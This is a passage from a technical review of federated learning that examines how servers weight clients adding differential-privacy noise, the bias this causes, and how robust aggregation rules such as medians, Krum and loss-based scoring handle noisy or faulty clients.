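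The experiments have no stated ε or clipping norm, so the noise carries no known privacy guarantee. A client that chooses zero noise has no differential privacy. With a clipping norm of 1, even the maximum noise scale of 0.1 would give a very weak guarantee. The noise multiplier would be 0.1, and the exact Gaussian relation gives an ε of about 92 for a single round at δ = $10^{-5}$. The results are evidence about robustness to noisy updates but do not show that WinFLoRA is accurate at a useful level of privacy.

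### What estimation does to privacy

Estimating the noise does not weaken a client's differential privacy, because the server calculates everything from updates that already contain the noise. This post-processing property applies to the matrix $L$ in Robust-HDP, even though $L$ approximates the clients' noiseless updates. Malekmohammadi and colleagues show that each client therefore keeps the ε and δ it chose.

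The server learns roughly how much noise each client adds, which may reveal which clients are most concerned about privacy. Differential privacy protects a client's data but doesn't hide the privacy level it chose.

The argument requires clients to add their noise before the server estimates anything. If a trusted server calculated weights from unprotected updates and added noise only to the average, one client's data could influence every weight, and the clipping norm would no longer bound how much that client can change the result. FedHDP avoids this problem by basing its weights on declared privacy levels and group sizes.

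Robust-HDP and WinFLoRA also require access to each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. Declared weights can still be used, because each client can multiply its update by its weight before encrypting it, but the server cannot check the declarations against individual updates.

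## When down-weighting noisy clients biases the model

When clients hold different data, cutting a noisy client's weight also changes what the model learns, and further training does not undo the change.

### Noise variance plus squared bias

FedAvg tries to minimise $\sum_k p_kF_k(\theta)$, where $p_k=n_k/n$ is client $k$'s share of the data. With other weights, training minimises $\sum_k w_kF_k(\theta)$ instead. Take a model with one parameter and quadratic losses of equal curvature, and let $\theta_k^*$ be the best value for client $k$'s own data. If each client uploads its best value plus noise, the average has mean squared error

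$$\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2+\Big(\sum_k(w_k-p_k)\theta_k^*\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the noise variance and the second is the squared bias. Inverse-variance weights minimise only the first.

Suppose hospitals A and B each hold half of the records, and we want to estimate the share of patients with a disease. Hospital A adds noise of scale 0.01 and hospital B adds noise of scale 0.1, so inverse-variance weighting gives B a weight of about 1%. If all of B's patients have the disease and none of A's do, the estimate is about 1%, although the true share is 50%.

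Usually the hospitals' shares will differ by some smaller amount $D$. Equal weights then leave more noise variance than inverse-variance weights, by

$$\frac{(\sigma_B^2-\sigma_A^2)^2}{4(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)},$$

while inverse-variance weights add a squared bias of

$$\frac{D^2(\sigma_B^2-\sigma_A^2)^2}{4(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)^2}.$$

Equal weights are better when $D^2>\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$, which here means a difference $D$ of more than about 0.1. The best weight for B is $(D^2/2+\sigma_A^2)/(D^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$. The table gives mean squared errors in units of $10^{-4}$.

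| Difference $D$ | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Best weight for B | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 1.0 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 25.3 | 7.0 | 11% | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 25.3 | 25.0 | 25% | 13.1 |
| 0.3 | 25.3 | 217 | 45% | 22.8 |
| 1 | 25.3 | 2,403 | 50% | 25.0 |

Over many rounds, the noise accumulates until it reaches its error floor, while the bias stays the same. With ρ = 0.9, the noise variance is 5.3 times as large as in a single round, and equal weights are better only if $D$ is above about 0.23.

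With many clients, the bias from down-weighting noisy ones depends largely on whether they hold unusual data. If noise and data are unrelated, and the clients' best values vary with variance $\tau^2$, the expected squared bias compared with equal weights is $\tau^2(1/K_{\text{eff}}-1/K)$. Nearly excluding one of ten clients adds only about $0.01\tau^2$. But if half the clients use strong privacy and their total weight falls from 50% to 10%, the bias is 40% of the difference between the two halves' average best values, however many clients there are.

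### Putting bias and noise on one scale

*Asking the Crowd the Right Question* instead treats clients as distorted views of a single truth and takes that truth as the target. For example, hospitals might examine the same disease with differently calibrated scanners. Client $k$'s loss is $F_0+h_k$, where $F_0$ is the loss on the truth and $h_k$ is the client's distortion. The gradient of $h_k$ at the minimum of $F_0$ is the client's bias, and its squared length is the bias energy.

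The weighted sum of these biases pulls the model away from the truth, and the extra loss is proportional to the squared length of that sum, up to factors that depend on the curvature. A better training algorithm can't remove it. If the biases are independent and zero on average, the expected squared length is $\sum_k w_k^2\zeta_k^2$, where $\zeta_k^2$ is client $k$'s expected bias energy. This has the same form as the noise variance, so the two can be added, and the best weights are

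$$w_k\propto\frac1{\zeta_k^2+s_k^2/M},$$

where $s_k^2$ is the variance of one gradient sample and $M$ the number of samples each client supplies.

Suppose client A has a bias energy of 1 and a noise variance of 1, while client B has a bias energy of 0.1 and a noise variance of 10. Inverse-variance weighting gives A ten times B's weight. After one sample each, A should get about five times B's weight. After 100 samples each, the noise has mostly averaged out, and B should get five times A's weight.

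This formula applies to noise in gradients. Fixed-scale noise added to finished uploads leaves an error floor, so its term would not shrink as $1/M$.

#### Estimating bias from disagreement

CROWD, the method in the paper, estimates the bias energies from the gradients that clients send anyway.

1. In each round, the server subtracts the plain average of all gradients from each client's gradient. The gradient of $F_0$ is common to all clients and cancels, which leaves the client's disagreement with the others plus noise.
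2. It averages each client's disagreement separately over odd and even rounds.
3. It takes the inner product of the two averages. Noise from different rounds is independent and contributes nothing on average, so the result estimates the squared length of the persistent disagreement. Squaring a single average would count leftover noise as bias.
4. It corrects for the fact that the average in step 1 already contains every client's bias.

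The server also needs an upper limit on each client's noise variance. It begins with equal weights and recalculates them at intervals that double. The method requires at least three clients because the disagreements of two clients are exact opposites, so the server cannot tell which one is biased.

No test can check the assumption that the clients' biases centre on zero. If every hospital's scanner reads 5% too high, the hospitals' uploads agree with each other and look the same as they would if the higher readings were correct.

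Under this assumption, CROWD also treats every persistent difference between clients as a distortion. If only one client holds examples of the digit 7, its updates will differ from the others' in every round, so CROWD will assign it a high bias energy and a low weight even if it adds no noise. The method therefore suits clients with badly calibrated instruments better than clients that serve different populations.

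#### Where weighting by noise did worse than equal weights

The paper tests the rules on 1,797 scans of handwritten digits divided among eight sites. In one version, each site's detector has its own calibration error, and a larger error makes the gradients both noisier and more biased. Weighting by noise therefore works well, reducing the excess loss to 0.778 times its level under equal weights, compared with 0.787 times for CROWD.

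In the other version, the detectors are equally good, but each site confuses labels in its own way, and the worst site is also the largest. Its gradients are biased but not especially noisy. Weighting by noise variance raised the excess loss to 1.07 times its level under equal weights, while CROWD lowered it to 0.875 times that level. Weights computed from the true bias energies lowered it only to 0.934 times that level, probably because the formula doesn't account for biases that cancel.

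The noise rule in these runs also multiplied each weight by the size of the site's dataset, which must have added to the harm when the largest site was the worst. The noise was ordinary variation between samples. Ignoring strong privacy noise would do more harm, so the comparison could have a different result in that case.

The results for neural networks are mixed. On characters by real writers, CROWD lowered the excess loss of a two-layer network by 5 to 11%, but accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Weighting by noise did better than CROWD with ten writers, but with 40 writers and artificially exaggerated styles, weighting by noise raised the excess loss to 1.43 times its level under equal weights. Neither rule beat equal weights on a small convolutional network. CROWD has a safeguard that returns to equal weights when the clients' biases overlap too much. It would have done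 so in 20 of the 22 two-layer runs, which would also have removed the gains.

### Robust-HDP with uneven labels

Malekmohammadi and colleagues tested Robust-HDP, which estimates noise from clients' uploads and weights clients by inverse variance, on MNIST data split unevenly among 60 clients. Each client held at most eight of the ten digits, and all used batches of 128. Robust-HDP was the most accurate method in five of nine privacy settings, leading by 0.03 to 4.5 points. When clients' ε values were spread evenly between 0.2 and 5, it reached 80.8%, compared with 84.4% for WeiAvg, which weights clients by ε, and 83.1% for weighting by dataset size.

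When batch sizes varied as well, Robust-HDP was best in only four settings. In one setting where WeiAvg won, Robust-HDP's weights were still close to those that minimise the noise, so poor noise estimates do not explain why it did worse. Six clients held more than half the total weight, so the effective number of clients was at most 22 out of 60.

Malekmohammadi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that clients with little memory add up the gradients of several small batches before taking a step. All clients can then use the same effective batch size, which makes their noise more similar, though each round has to wait for the slower clients. Limiting clients to eight of the ten digits creates only mild skew. They leave stronger skew to future work and point to methods that train a separate model for each group of similar clients.

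In an experiment with FedHDP, where a trusted server adds the noise, the best weights changed with the data. Aldaghri and colleagues gave each of 2,000 clients images of a single digit and let 5% of them opt out of privacy. When the opt-outs were chosen at random, the best reported setting gave a private client 1% of an opt-out's weight. When all the opt-outs held the digit 7, the best reported weight was 10%, because the model could learn the other nine digits only from private clients.

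### Client selection is weighting over time

A server can also favour less noisy clients by picking them more often. If it picks client $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and weights that client's update by $w_k$, the client's long-run influence is roughly proportional to $\pi_kw_k$. Halving the probability then has the same effect on the objective as halving the weight.

Xu and colleagues choose the sampling probabilities by minimising a bound on the training error. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, 6,000 clients form three equal groups with ε of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the server calls 0.69%, 1.89% and 3.42% of them per round. The group with the strictest privacy (ε = 0.5) supplies 11.5% of the updates. The server then multiplies each group's summed update by a factor proportional to the square of the number of clients called. As the algorithm is written, the strictest group gets 0.7% of the total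 weight and the least strict gets 85%.

The paper's privacy theorem implies that selecting a group of clients less often reduces the group's noise only by reducing its weight. For a fixed ε, the noise in the sum of a group's updates and the number of updates in that sum are both proportional to the fraction of the group that the server selects, so the noise in the group's average is the same at any fraction. The server could restore the original objective by dividing each update by its client's selection probability, but that would bring back the noise.

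Three of their four datasets are spread evenly among clients, so the experiments on them can't reveal this bias. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* reports that privacy-aware selection improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 10% over existing methods, but overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy for a small group falls.

Client selection can also undermine CROWD. If the participating clients share a bias that the absent clients lack, their updates are all biased in the same way, and no weighting of those updates removes the bias. Choosing clients at random avoids this problem.

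### Who loses influence

People who want strong privacy may differ from everyone else in ways relevant to the model's predictions. Patients with a stigmatised illness, for example, may be more likely to ask for it. If the server gives their noisy updates little weight, the model may work worst for them.

Even when the opt-outs are a random 5% of clients, the global model can be less accurate for the other clients than for the opt-outs. Aldaghri and colleagues measured this on FEMNIST by testing the model on each client's data and on a test set held by the server.

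| Weight of a private client relative to an opt-out | Private clients | Opt-outs | Server's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.1 | 77.9% | 83.9% | 76.5% |
| 0.01 | 77.3% | 86.7% | 74.9% |

Reducing the relative weight to 0.1 helped both groups, especially the opt-outs. At 0.01, the opt-outs gained another 2.8 points, but the private clients lost 0.6. The gap between the groups was 7.5 points in the test where all opt-outs held the digit 7, compared with 0.9 when the opt-outs were chosen at random.

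Inverse-variance weights do not always disadvantage small groups. When clients differ only in how much data they hold, their updates are about equally noisy, so a client with little data gets more weight than it would under FedAvg. In this setting on CIFAR-10, Malekmohammadi and colleagues found that the smallest client's accuracy was 0.6 to 7.6 points higher with Robust-HDP than with dataset-size weights at four of five privacy levels. However, a single client's accuracy is a noisy measure.

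Bias against a group may also be hard to detect at the server. *FedPF* (2025) shows that stricter differential privacy weakens the signal available for detecting and correcting demographic bias.

### The incentive to add noise

Weights that favour low-noise clients reward clients for giving up privacy, and WinFLoRA does this by design. But clients also have an incentive to add noise, because each keeps the privacy it gains from its own noise while all of them share the harm to the model.

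*Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* models this as a game. Each client chooses its noise scale $\sigma$ to minimise a weighted sum of the model's error and its own privacy loss, which is proportional to $1/\sigma$. The server uses inverse-variance weights, so the error depends on the scale of the averaged noise. The paper concludes that selfish clients add too much noise and that the sum of their objectives can be arbitrarily many times its minimum.

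That conclusion is right, but the equilibrium in the paper is not one if more than three clients are identical. Take 100 identical clients, leave out a small second-order term, and choose units so that a client's cost is

$$\Big(\sum_j\frac1{\sigma_j^2}\Big)^{-1/2}+\frac1{\sigma_k}.$$

The paper's condition gives every client σ = 31.6 and a cost of 3.19. But a client could then lower its cost to 1.95 by cutting its noise to about 1.1, or to 3.18 by adding unlimited noise. The paper finds the point where the slope of the cost is zero, which here is a local maximum. Halving the noise scale doubles a client's privacy cost but quadruples its precision, so moderate noise is a poor compromise.

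In a true equilibrium of this example, one client chooses σ = 1 and the other 99 add unlimited noise, so in effect only the first client trains the model. The total cost is 101, compared with a minimum of 20 when that client chooses σ = 0.1. The ratio of the equilibrium cost to the minimum grows as half the square root of the number of clients, so it has no upper limit.

The paper's remedy is to charge each client in proportion to the squared distance between its upload and the plain average, and to refund a fixed amount so that payments balance on average. The server does not have to verify anyone's noise. With these payments, the example has an equilibrium in which every client uses σ ≈ 3.2, with a total cost of 63. That total is above the minimum, but it doesn't require one client to sacrifice its privacy for the rest.

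Charging clients for their updates' distance from the average causes trouble when they hold different data. A client with unusual data sends an update that is far from the average even without noise, so it pays more for contributing data that the others lack, and it might leave.

### Ways to limit the bias

One remedy is to give each client its own model, as FedHDP does. On FEMNIST, with a relative weight of 0.01, this reduced the gap between opt-outs and private clients from 9.4 points to 3.5. The gap disappeared in the experiment with single-digit clients, but a personal model can score nearly 100% there by always predicting the same digit. Personal models also can't help a client recognise a class that it has no examples of and that the global model has barely learned.

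Another answer is to mix inverse-variance weights with data-size weights:

$$w_k=(1-\lambda)\,p_k+\lambda\,\frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Let $V$ be the extra noise variance under data-size weights and $b^2$ the squared bias under inverse-variance weights. For quadratic losses, the error of the mixture exceeds the minimum noise variance by

$$(1-\lambda)^2V+\lambda^2b^2,$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=V/(V+b^2)$. The server rarely knows $b$, but λ = ½ is a reasonable hedge. It removes three quarters of the extra noise variance and leaves only a quarter of the squared bias. In the earlier example with ten clients and one faulty noise scale of 0.1, the faulty client keeps a weight of 5.1%, and the variance is $3.6\times10^{-5}$, about a third of its value under equal weights.

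A server can also give each client a minimum weight, such as half its share of the data. If the server knows which clients belong to the same group, it can fix each group's total weight and use inverse-variance weights only within the group. Privacy-seeking clients then keep their combined influence, and how much averaging reduces their noise depends on how many of them there are.

Both mixtures and minimum weights leave the model exposed to extreme noise. If the faulty client's noise scale were 1 instead of 0.1, a minimum weight of 5% would let through noise of scale 0.05, five times the noise in a single correct client's upload.

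## Medians, distance filters and loss scores against heavily noisy clients

Some aggregation rules can tolerate extreme noise without estimating any client's noise scale, because they limit how far a single client's update can move the result. Most come from research on Byzantine clients, which may send the server anything, either through a fault or on purpose.

### Why fixed weights fail

If the server fixes the weights in advance, the variance of the averaged noise is at least $w_j^2\sigma_j^2$ for every client $j$. A large enough $\sigma_j$ therefore makes the variance arbitrarily large, even if the client's weight is small but positive.

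*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) cites a stronger result by Blanchard and colleagues, that no linear combination of updates withstands even one Byzantine client. If the other clients' weighted sum is $v$, client $j$, with weight $w_j$, can turn the result into any vector $u$ by sending $(u-v)/w_j$. Inverse-variance weights avoid this problem for random noise because they shrink as the noise grows, but only if the server knows or can estimate the noise.

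### Medians and trimmed means

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. A client with very large noise lands at one end of the list, and how far out it lands doesn't affect the median.

When all clients share the same noiseless update, the median of many values has a variance of about $1/(4Kf^2)$, where $f$ is the average of the clients' probability densities at the centre. A Gaussian of scale $\sigma_j$ has density $1/(\sigma_j\sqrt{2\pi})$ there, so

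$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{median})\approx\frac\pi2\cdot\frac{K}{\big(\sum_j1/\sigma_j\big)^2}.$$

If one $\sigma_j$ grows without limit, its term in the sum goes to zero and the median's variance stays finite. If all clients have the same $\sigma$, the median's variance is $\frac\pi2\sigma^2/K$, 57% more than the mean's.

The trimmed mean discards a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2 and equal Gaussian noise, its variance is only about 14% above the mean's, but it protects less against noisy clients than the median does. With ten clients it removes two values from each end, so if three noisy values fall at the same end, one of them stays in the average.

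The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the uploads, with each upload treated as a single point. The server can start from the plain mean, weight each upload by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate, average again, and repeat until the estimate settles. In a large model where noise dominates, client $k$'s distance is roughly $\sigma_k\sqrt d$, so its weight is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, and the variance is the formula above without the factor π/2. When clients are equally noisy, the geometric median is therefore almost the same as the mean.

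These rules also suppress differences that come from data. If two of ten clients need a parameter to be 1 and the other eight need it to be 0, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0. (Equal noise much larger than 1 on every client would bring the expected median back towards 0.2, because the two groups' values would then overlap.)

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum assumes that at most $f$ of the $K$ clients are faulty. For each upload, the server adds up the squared distances to the $K-f-2$ nearest other uploads, then uses the upload with the lowest total as the new global model. Multi-Krum averages several of the uploads with the lowest totals.

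When noise dominates, the squared distance between uploads $j$ and $k$ is close to $d(\sigma_j^2+\sigma_k^2)$. Krum therefore ranks clients by noise quite reliably, although it was not designed to. But it keeps only one upload. With equally noisy clients, this leaves a variance of nearly $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2/K$. In a large model, the chosen upload is hardly less noisy than the rest because their noise vectors all have almost the same length.

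The table gives the variances under the rules for the ten-client example, in units of $10^{-5}$. The figures for the median and the trimmed mean come from large-sample formulas. With only ten clients, the true value of the median's first entry is about 1.38.

| Rule | All ten clients at 0.01 | One client at 0.1 | One client with unlimited noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.00 | 10.9 | unlimited |
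| Median | 1.57 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| Geometric median | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Krum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping nine | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Krum avoids the faulty client and still leaves almost as much noise as a plain mean that includes it.

### Scoring clients on the server's own data

A server with some trusted, labelled data can test the uploads directly. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, propose the following procedure.

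1. The server measures the loss of every uploaded model on its own dataset and sorts the models from best to worst.
2. It starts with the best model and adds the next one to the running average.
3. If the loss falls, it continues down the list. Once the loss fails to fall, it stops and keeps the previous average.

Parameter noise raises the loss, so when clients have similar data, ranking them by loss again ranks them by noise. Adding the faulty client to the average of the nine correct ones lowers the expected loss only if its noise scale is below about 1.45 times theirs, the threshold found earlier for equal weights. If all clients are equally noisy, each addition lowers the expected loss, so FedGreed tends to keep them all and loses little of the benefit of averaging. Differences in the clients' data can interfere, because FedGreed stops adding clients the first time the loss rises, even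 if adding more would lower it again.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method. The server splits the losses into two clusters, starting from the lowest and highest values, and averages the clients in the low-loss cluster. It always forms two clusters, even when no client is faulty, so it discards some good uploads. This reduced accuracy only slightly in the paper's noiseless runs, to 67.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 67.3% for the mean.

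*Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents FedIF, which needs only one gradient on the server's data per round. The server scales each client's update to unit length and takes its inner product with the direction that would lower the server's loss. It rescales these scores so that the worst client in the round gets 0 and the best gets 1, smooths them over rounds, and weights clients in proportion to the smoothed scores.

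Dividing by the update's length penalises noise. Zero-mean noise leaves the expected inner product unchanged but makes the update longer, so a very noisy client's score before rescaling is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma_k$. Rescaling hurts when clients are equally noisy, because it stretches chance differences in their scores over the whole range from 0 to 1. Ten clients with evenly spaced scores would count as only about seven equally weighted ones, although smoothing reduces the loss.

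The formula printed in the FedIF paper makes the weights sum to one over all clients, not just those selected for the round, so an implementation has to renormalise them over the selected clients before averaging the models.

### Experiments with some noisy clients

In the FedGreed experiments, 3, 5 or 8 of the 10 clients added Gaussian noise to their updates from round 10 of 50. The noise had a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, which is a scale of about 0.32. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the noisy rounds and three runs, for clients with a mildly uneven mix of classes.

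| Rule | CIFAR-10, 3 noisy | CIFAR-10, 5 noisy | Fashion-MNIST, 3 noisy | Fashion-MNIST, 5 noisy | MNIST, 3 noisy | MNIST, 5 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGreed | 63.35 | 61.62 | 87.72 | 87.17 | 98.08 | 97.93 |
| Multi-Krum | 63.36 | 10.96 | 87.58 | 86.61 | 98.15 | 97.88 |
| Krum | 52.51 | 46.73 | 75.82 | 75.72 | 92.41 | 94.24 |
| Median | 14.26 | 10.48 | 81.64 | 12.13 | 97.02 | 9.80 |
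| Trimmed mean | 12.77 | 10.65 | 48.20 | 10.00 | 36.71 | 10.21 |
| Mean | 10.98 | 10.79 | 28.90 | 10.00 | 10.41 | 10.11 |

Without noise, the mean reached about 65%, 89% and 98% on the three datasets.

The non-zero mean makes this fault worse than the noise considered so far. Three noisy clients push every parameter of the plain average up by 0.03 per round, and averaging over more noisy clients does not remove the shift. The non-zero mean also makes noisy values more likely to fall on the same side of the correct ones. Assuming the noise is much larger than the differences between correct clients, all three noisy values fall on one side for about 30% of parameters, too many for the trimmed mean to remove. With five noisy clients, all five values fall on one side for about 10% of parameters, and one of the two middle values averaged to get the median is then noisy.

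The median's collapse on CIFAR-10 with only three noisy clients is harder to explain. Its error in each parameter should stay within the spread of the correct values, but with many parameters and a wide spread, the total error may still have been large enough to cause the collapse.

With eight of the ten clients noisy, FedGreed kept 83.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 96.9% on MNIST, but fell to 32.8% on CIFAR-10. No other rule exceeded 40% on any of the three datasets. The test is unfair to Krum and Multi-Krum because their faulty-client count was set to eight, which leaves $10-8-2=0$ neighbours to compare each update with.

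Strongly uneven data reversed the ranking. On Fashion-MNIST with three noisy clients, FedGreed's accuracy fell to 19.4%, while Multi-Krum reached 79.8% and the median 64.8%. On CIFAR-10, FedGreed was at chance level and Multi-Krum reached 23.8%. On MNIST, FedGreed still reached 95.5%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a correct client with only a few classes can have as high a loss on the server's balanced data as a noisy client. Distance can still separate the two if the noise is larger than the differences between correct updates.

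Krum performed badly on strongly uneven data even without noise. It scored about 20% on CIFAR-10, 21% on Fashion-MNIST and 33% on MNIST, where the mean scored 50%, 82% and 97%. Krum selects a single client's model, which performs poorly on classes missing from that client's data.

The clustering experiments used evenly spread data and a larger fault, with five of ten clients adding noise of mean 0.25 and variance 1. Clustering reached 64.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 98.3% on MNIST. Multi-Krum did about as well, at 65.4%, 88.7% and 98.3%, and Krum scored one to six points lower. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median all scored below 15% on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and around 34% on Fashion-MNIST.

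Multi-Krum's 11% on CIFAR-10 in the FedGreed table is therefore surprising, because the noise there was smaller. Uneven data may partly explain it. The three-run averages are also unreliable, as one of Multi-Krum's noiseless MNIST results in the same study is 50.4%, while every comparable result is about 98%.

Both studies gave Krum and Multi-Krum the true number of noisy clients, which a real server would not have. The loss-based methods also had an advantage, because on CIFAR-10 the server scored models with 5,000 labelled test images, as many as the average client had for training.

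#### Smaller noise and more clients

Tang and colleagues tested FedIF with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Between 50% and 70% of the clients added noise to their local models. These are the results on CIFAR-10, in percent. AFedSV is a slower method that estimates each client's contribution by testing many combinations of uploads.

| Rule | No noise | 50% noisy, σ = 0.05 | 50% noisy, σ = 0.1 | 60% noisy, σ = 0.1 |
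|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.52 | 56.65 | 40.24 | 36.65 |
| Krum | 47.35 | 47.36 | 47.99 | 46.69 |
| AFedSV | 63.06 | 59.61 | 54.34 | 50.12 |
| FedIF | 63.60 | 59.45 | 56.09 | 56.10 |

Krum's accuracy is flat across noise levels, as expected from a rule that always selects a clean upload and ignores the rest. Without noise, Krum is 15 points less accurate than plain averaging. Plain averaging still beats it at σ = 0.05, even though half the clients are noisy. Krum is more accurate only at σ = 0.1, where FedIF does better still.

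On Fashion-MNIST, Krum did worse than FedAvg in every noisy setting, and its accuracy fell to 56.3% with 70% of clients noisy at σ = 0.1. About 2% of rounds in that setting would contain no clean client, leaving Krum only noisy updates to select from. Such rounds are very rare when half the clients are noisy, yet Krum still dropped from 84.8% to 73.6% in that setting. AFedSV and FedIF stayed between 83% and 88%. FedIF took about 0.2 seconds to combine a round's uploads, compared with 71 to 92 seconds for AFedSV. FedIF used 2,000 labelled images on the server, four times as many as the average client had on CIFAR-10.

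#### Noise instead of an update

A client can also send only noise in place of its update. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 clients in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. The noise had a variance four times the square of the honest update, so it was about twice as large as the update it replaced. With four such clients, FedAvg reached 76% accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, while the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Multi-Krum all reached 87 to 90%. Karakulev and colleagues describe FedAvg as robust to this fault too, but their results contradict this.

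When up to nine clients sent noise, with the number changing between rounds, FedAvg's accuracy fell to about 67%. The geometric median reached 82% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 89% for Multi-Krum. The geometric median probably did worse because it still gives noise only twice the length of a normal update about half a normal client's weight. The paper's own method also reached 89%, without needing the number of faulty clients as an input. It estimates the probability that each client is honest from the distance between the client's update and the current average, recomputes the average with those probabilities as weights, and repeats.

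An earlier study, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), suggested that modest random noise is a weak test of aggregation rules. In it, 20 of 100 clients replaced their models with random draws fitted to the mean and spread of all clients' values. Because such draws are no more extreme than honest models, they changed the error under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median by at most one percentage point for a neural network on MNIST. Updates designed to defeat the aggregation rule did far more damage.

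The same study measured how much accuracy the robust rules lose when no client is faulty. On CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images, the error was 9% with the mean, 17% with either the median or the trimmed mean, and 29% with Krum.

### Privacy noise hides outliers

The correct clients in these experiments added no noise. When correct clients add noise for privacy, their uploads spread out, so a faulty upload has to be further from the others before it looks unusual.

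In the earlier privacy example, with a million parameters, noise of scale 9.7 and updates of length at most 1, the squared distance between two correct uploads is about $1.9\times10^8$, with a standard deviation of about 270,000. A fixed error of length $B$ in one upload adds about $B^2$ to its squared distances from the others, so an error of length 900 raises them by only about three standard deviations. In an average over 1,000 clients, that error would move the model by 0.9, nearly as far as all the honest updates together can.

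Extra random noise is easier to spot. In a model this large, a client with just 1% more noise variance than the others is noticeably further from them. A distance rule can therefore still find clients with heavier Gaussian noise despite the privacy noise, which mainly hides errors that point in a particular direction.

Guerraoui and colleagues turned the problem into a condition on the batch size. The usual proofs for robust rules require the spread of the honest gradients to be small compared with the true gradient $g$:

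$$\frac{\sqrt{V+d\sigma^2}}{\|g\|}\le k.$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary variance between batches, and $k$ depends on the rule and the share of faulty clients. For a rule that averages the tightest group of $K-f$ updates, $k=(K-f)/(\sqrt8f)$, or about 3.2 with 10 faulty clients out of 100. With a million parameters, batches of 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = $10^{-5}$ per step, privacy noise alone makes the left side at least 194, so meeting the condition would take batches of about 6,100 examples. For Krum and the median, the required batch size grows with $\sqrt{Kd}$.

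A model with only 69 parameters, trained to recognise phishing websites, could cope with either privacy noise or deliberate attacks using batches of 50, but needed batches of 500 to cope with both. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may still work when the condition is not met.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, showed that the conflict is real but can be much milder. Suppose $f$ of $K$ clients are faulty, each client holds $m$ records, and the server is not trusted with them. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case training error of any method that protects each record is at least of order

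$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2Km^2}+\frac fK\cdot\frac1{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac fK\,G^2,$$

where $G$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The first term is the cost of privacy and the last is the cost of robustness. The middle term arises only when a method must provide both, and it is $f/d$ times the first. With ten faulty clients and a million parameters it is negligible.

Reaching that limit requires a suitable aggregation rule. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, Allouah and colleagues' upper bound has an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term, so that term is $f$ times the privacy cost instead of $f/d$ times. Their own rule, SMEA, measures the variance of every group of $K-f$ uploads in the direction where that group varies most. It then averages the group for which this variance is smallest. Privacy noise spreads evenly over all directions, so it increases the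 variance in any one direction much less than the total variance. But with 20 clients, five of them faulty, SMEA has to examine 15,504 groups. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* mentions a faster variant, the Covariance Bound Agnostic-Filter.

That paper also shows that the conflict affects different kinds of error differently. With weak privacy, more noise widens the worst-case gap between training and test loss because it makes the robust rule perform worse. With strong privacy, the faulty clients can no longer tell whether a given record is in the training data, and more noise narrows the gap.

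Other work finds the same interaction. The convergence rate in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) contains a term that depends on both privacy noise and robust aggregation. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) combines clipping and Gaussian noise with a trimmed mean for banks and hospitals, and uses simulations to identify where the combination fails.

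A trusted server can avoid much of the problem by filtering the uploads first and adding noise afterwards. But one client can change a robust rule's output a lot. If a small change makes Krum switch to a different upload, for example, the whole model changes, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by mixing each client's message with the previous round's noisy aggregate before applying the robust rule. If the new message makes up a tenth of the mixture, a change in it has a tenth of the effect.

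For strongly convex losses, the resulting error is provably the best possible up to a constant factor. With $f$ faulty clients out of $K$, the privacy part of the bound is proportional to $(1+f/K)/(K-f)^2$, so ten faulty clients out of 100 raise it by about 36%.

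## Reducing the damage when every client is equally noisy

When all clients have the same noise scale, inverse-variance weighting gives every client equal weight, so reweighting can't reduce the noise further. Accuracy can then improve only if clients add less noise for the same privacy or the model tolerates more noise.

### Splitting the noise between clients

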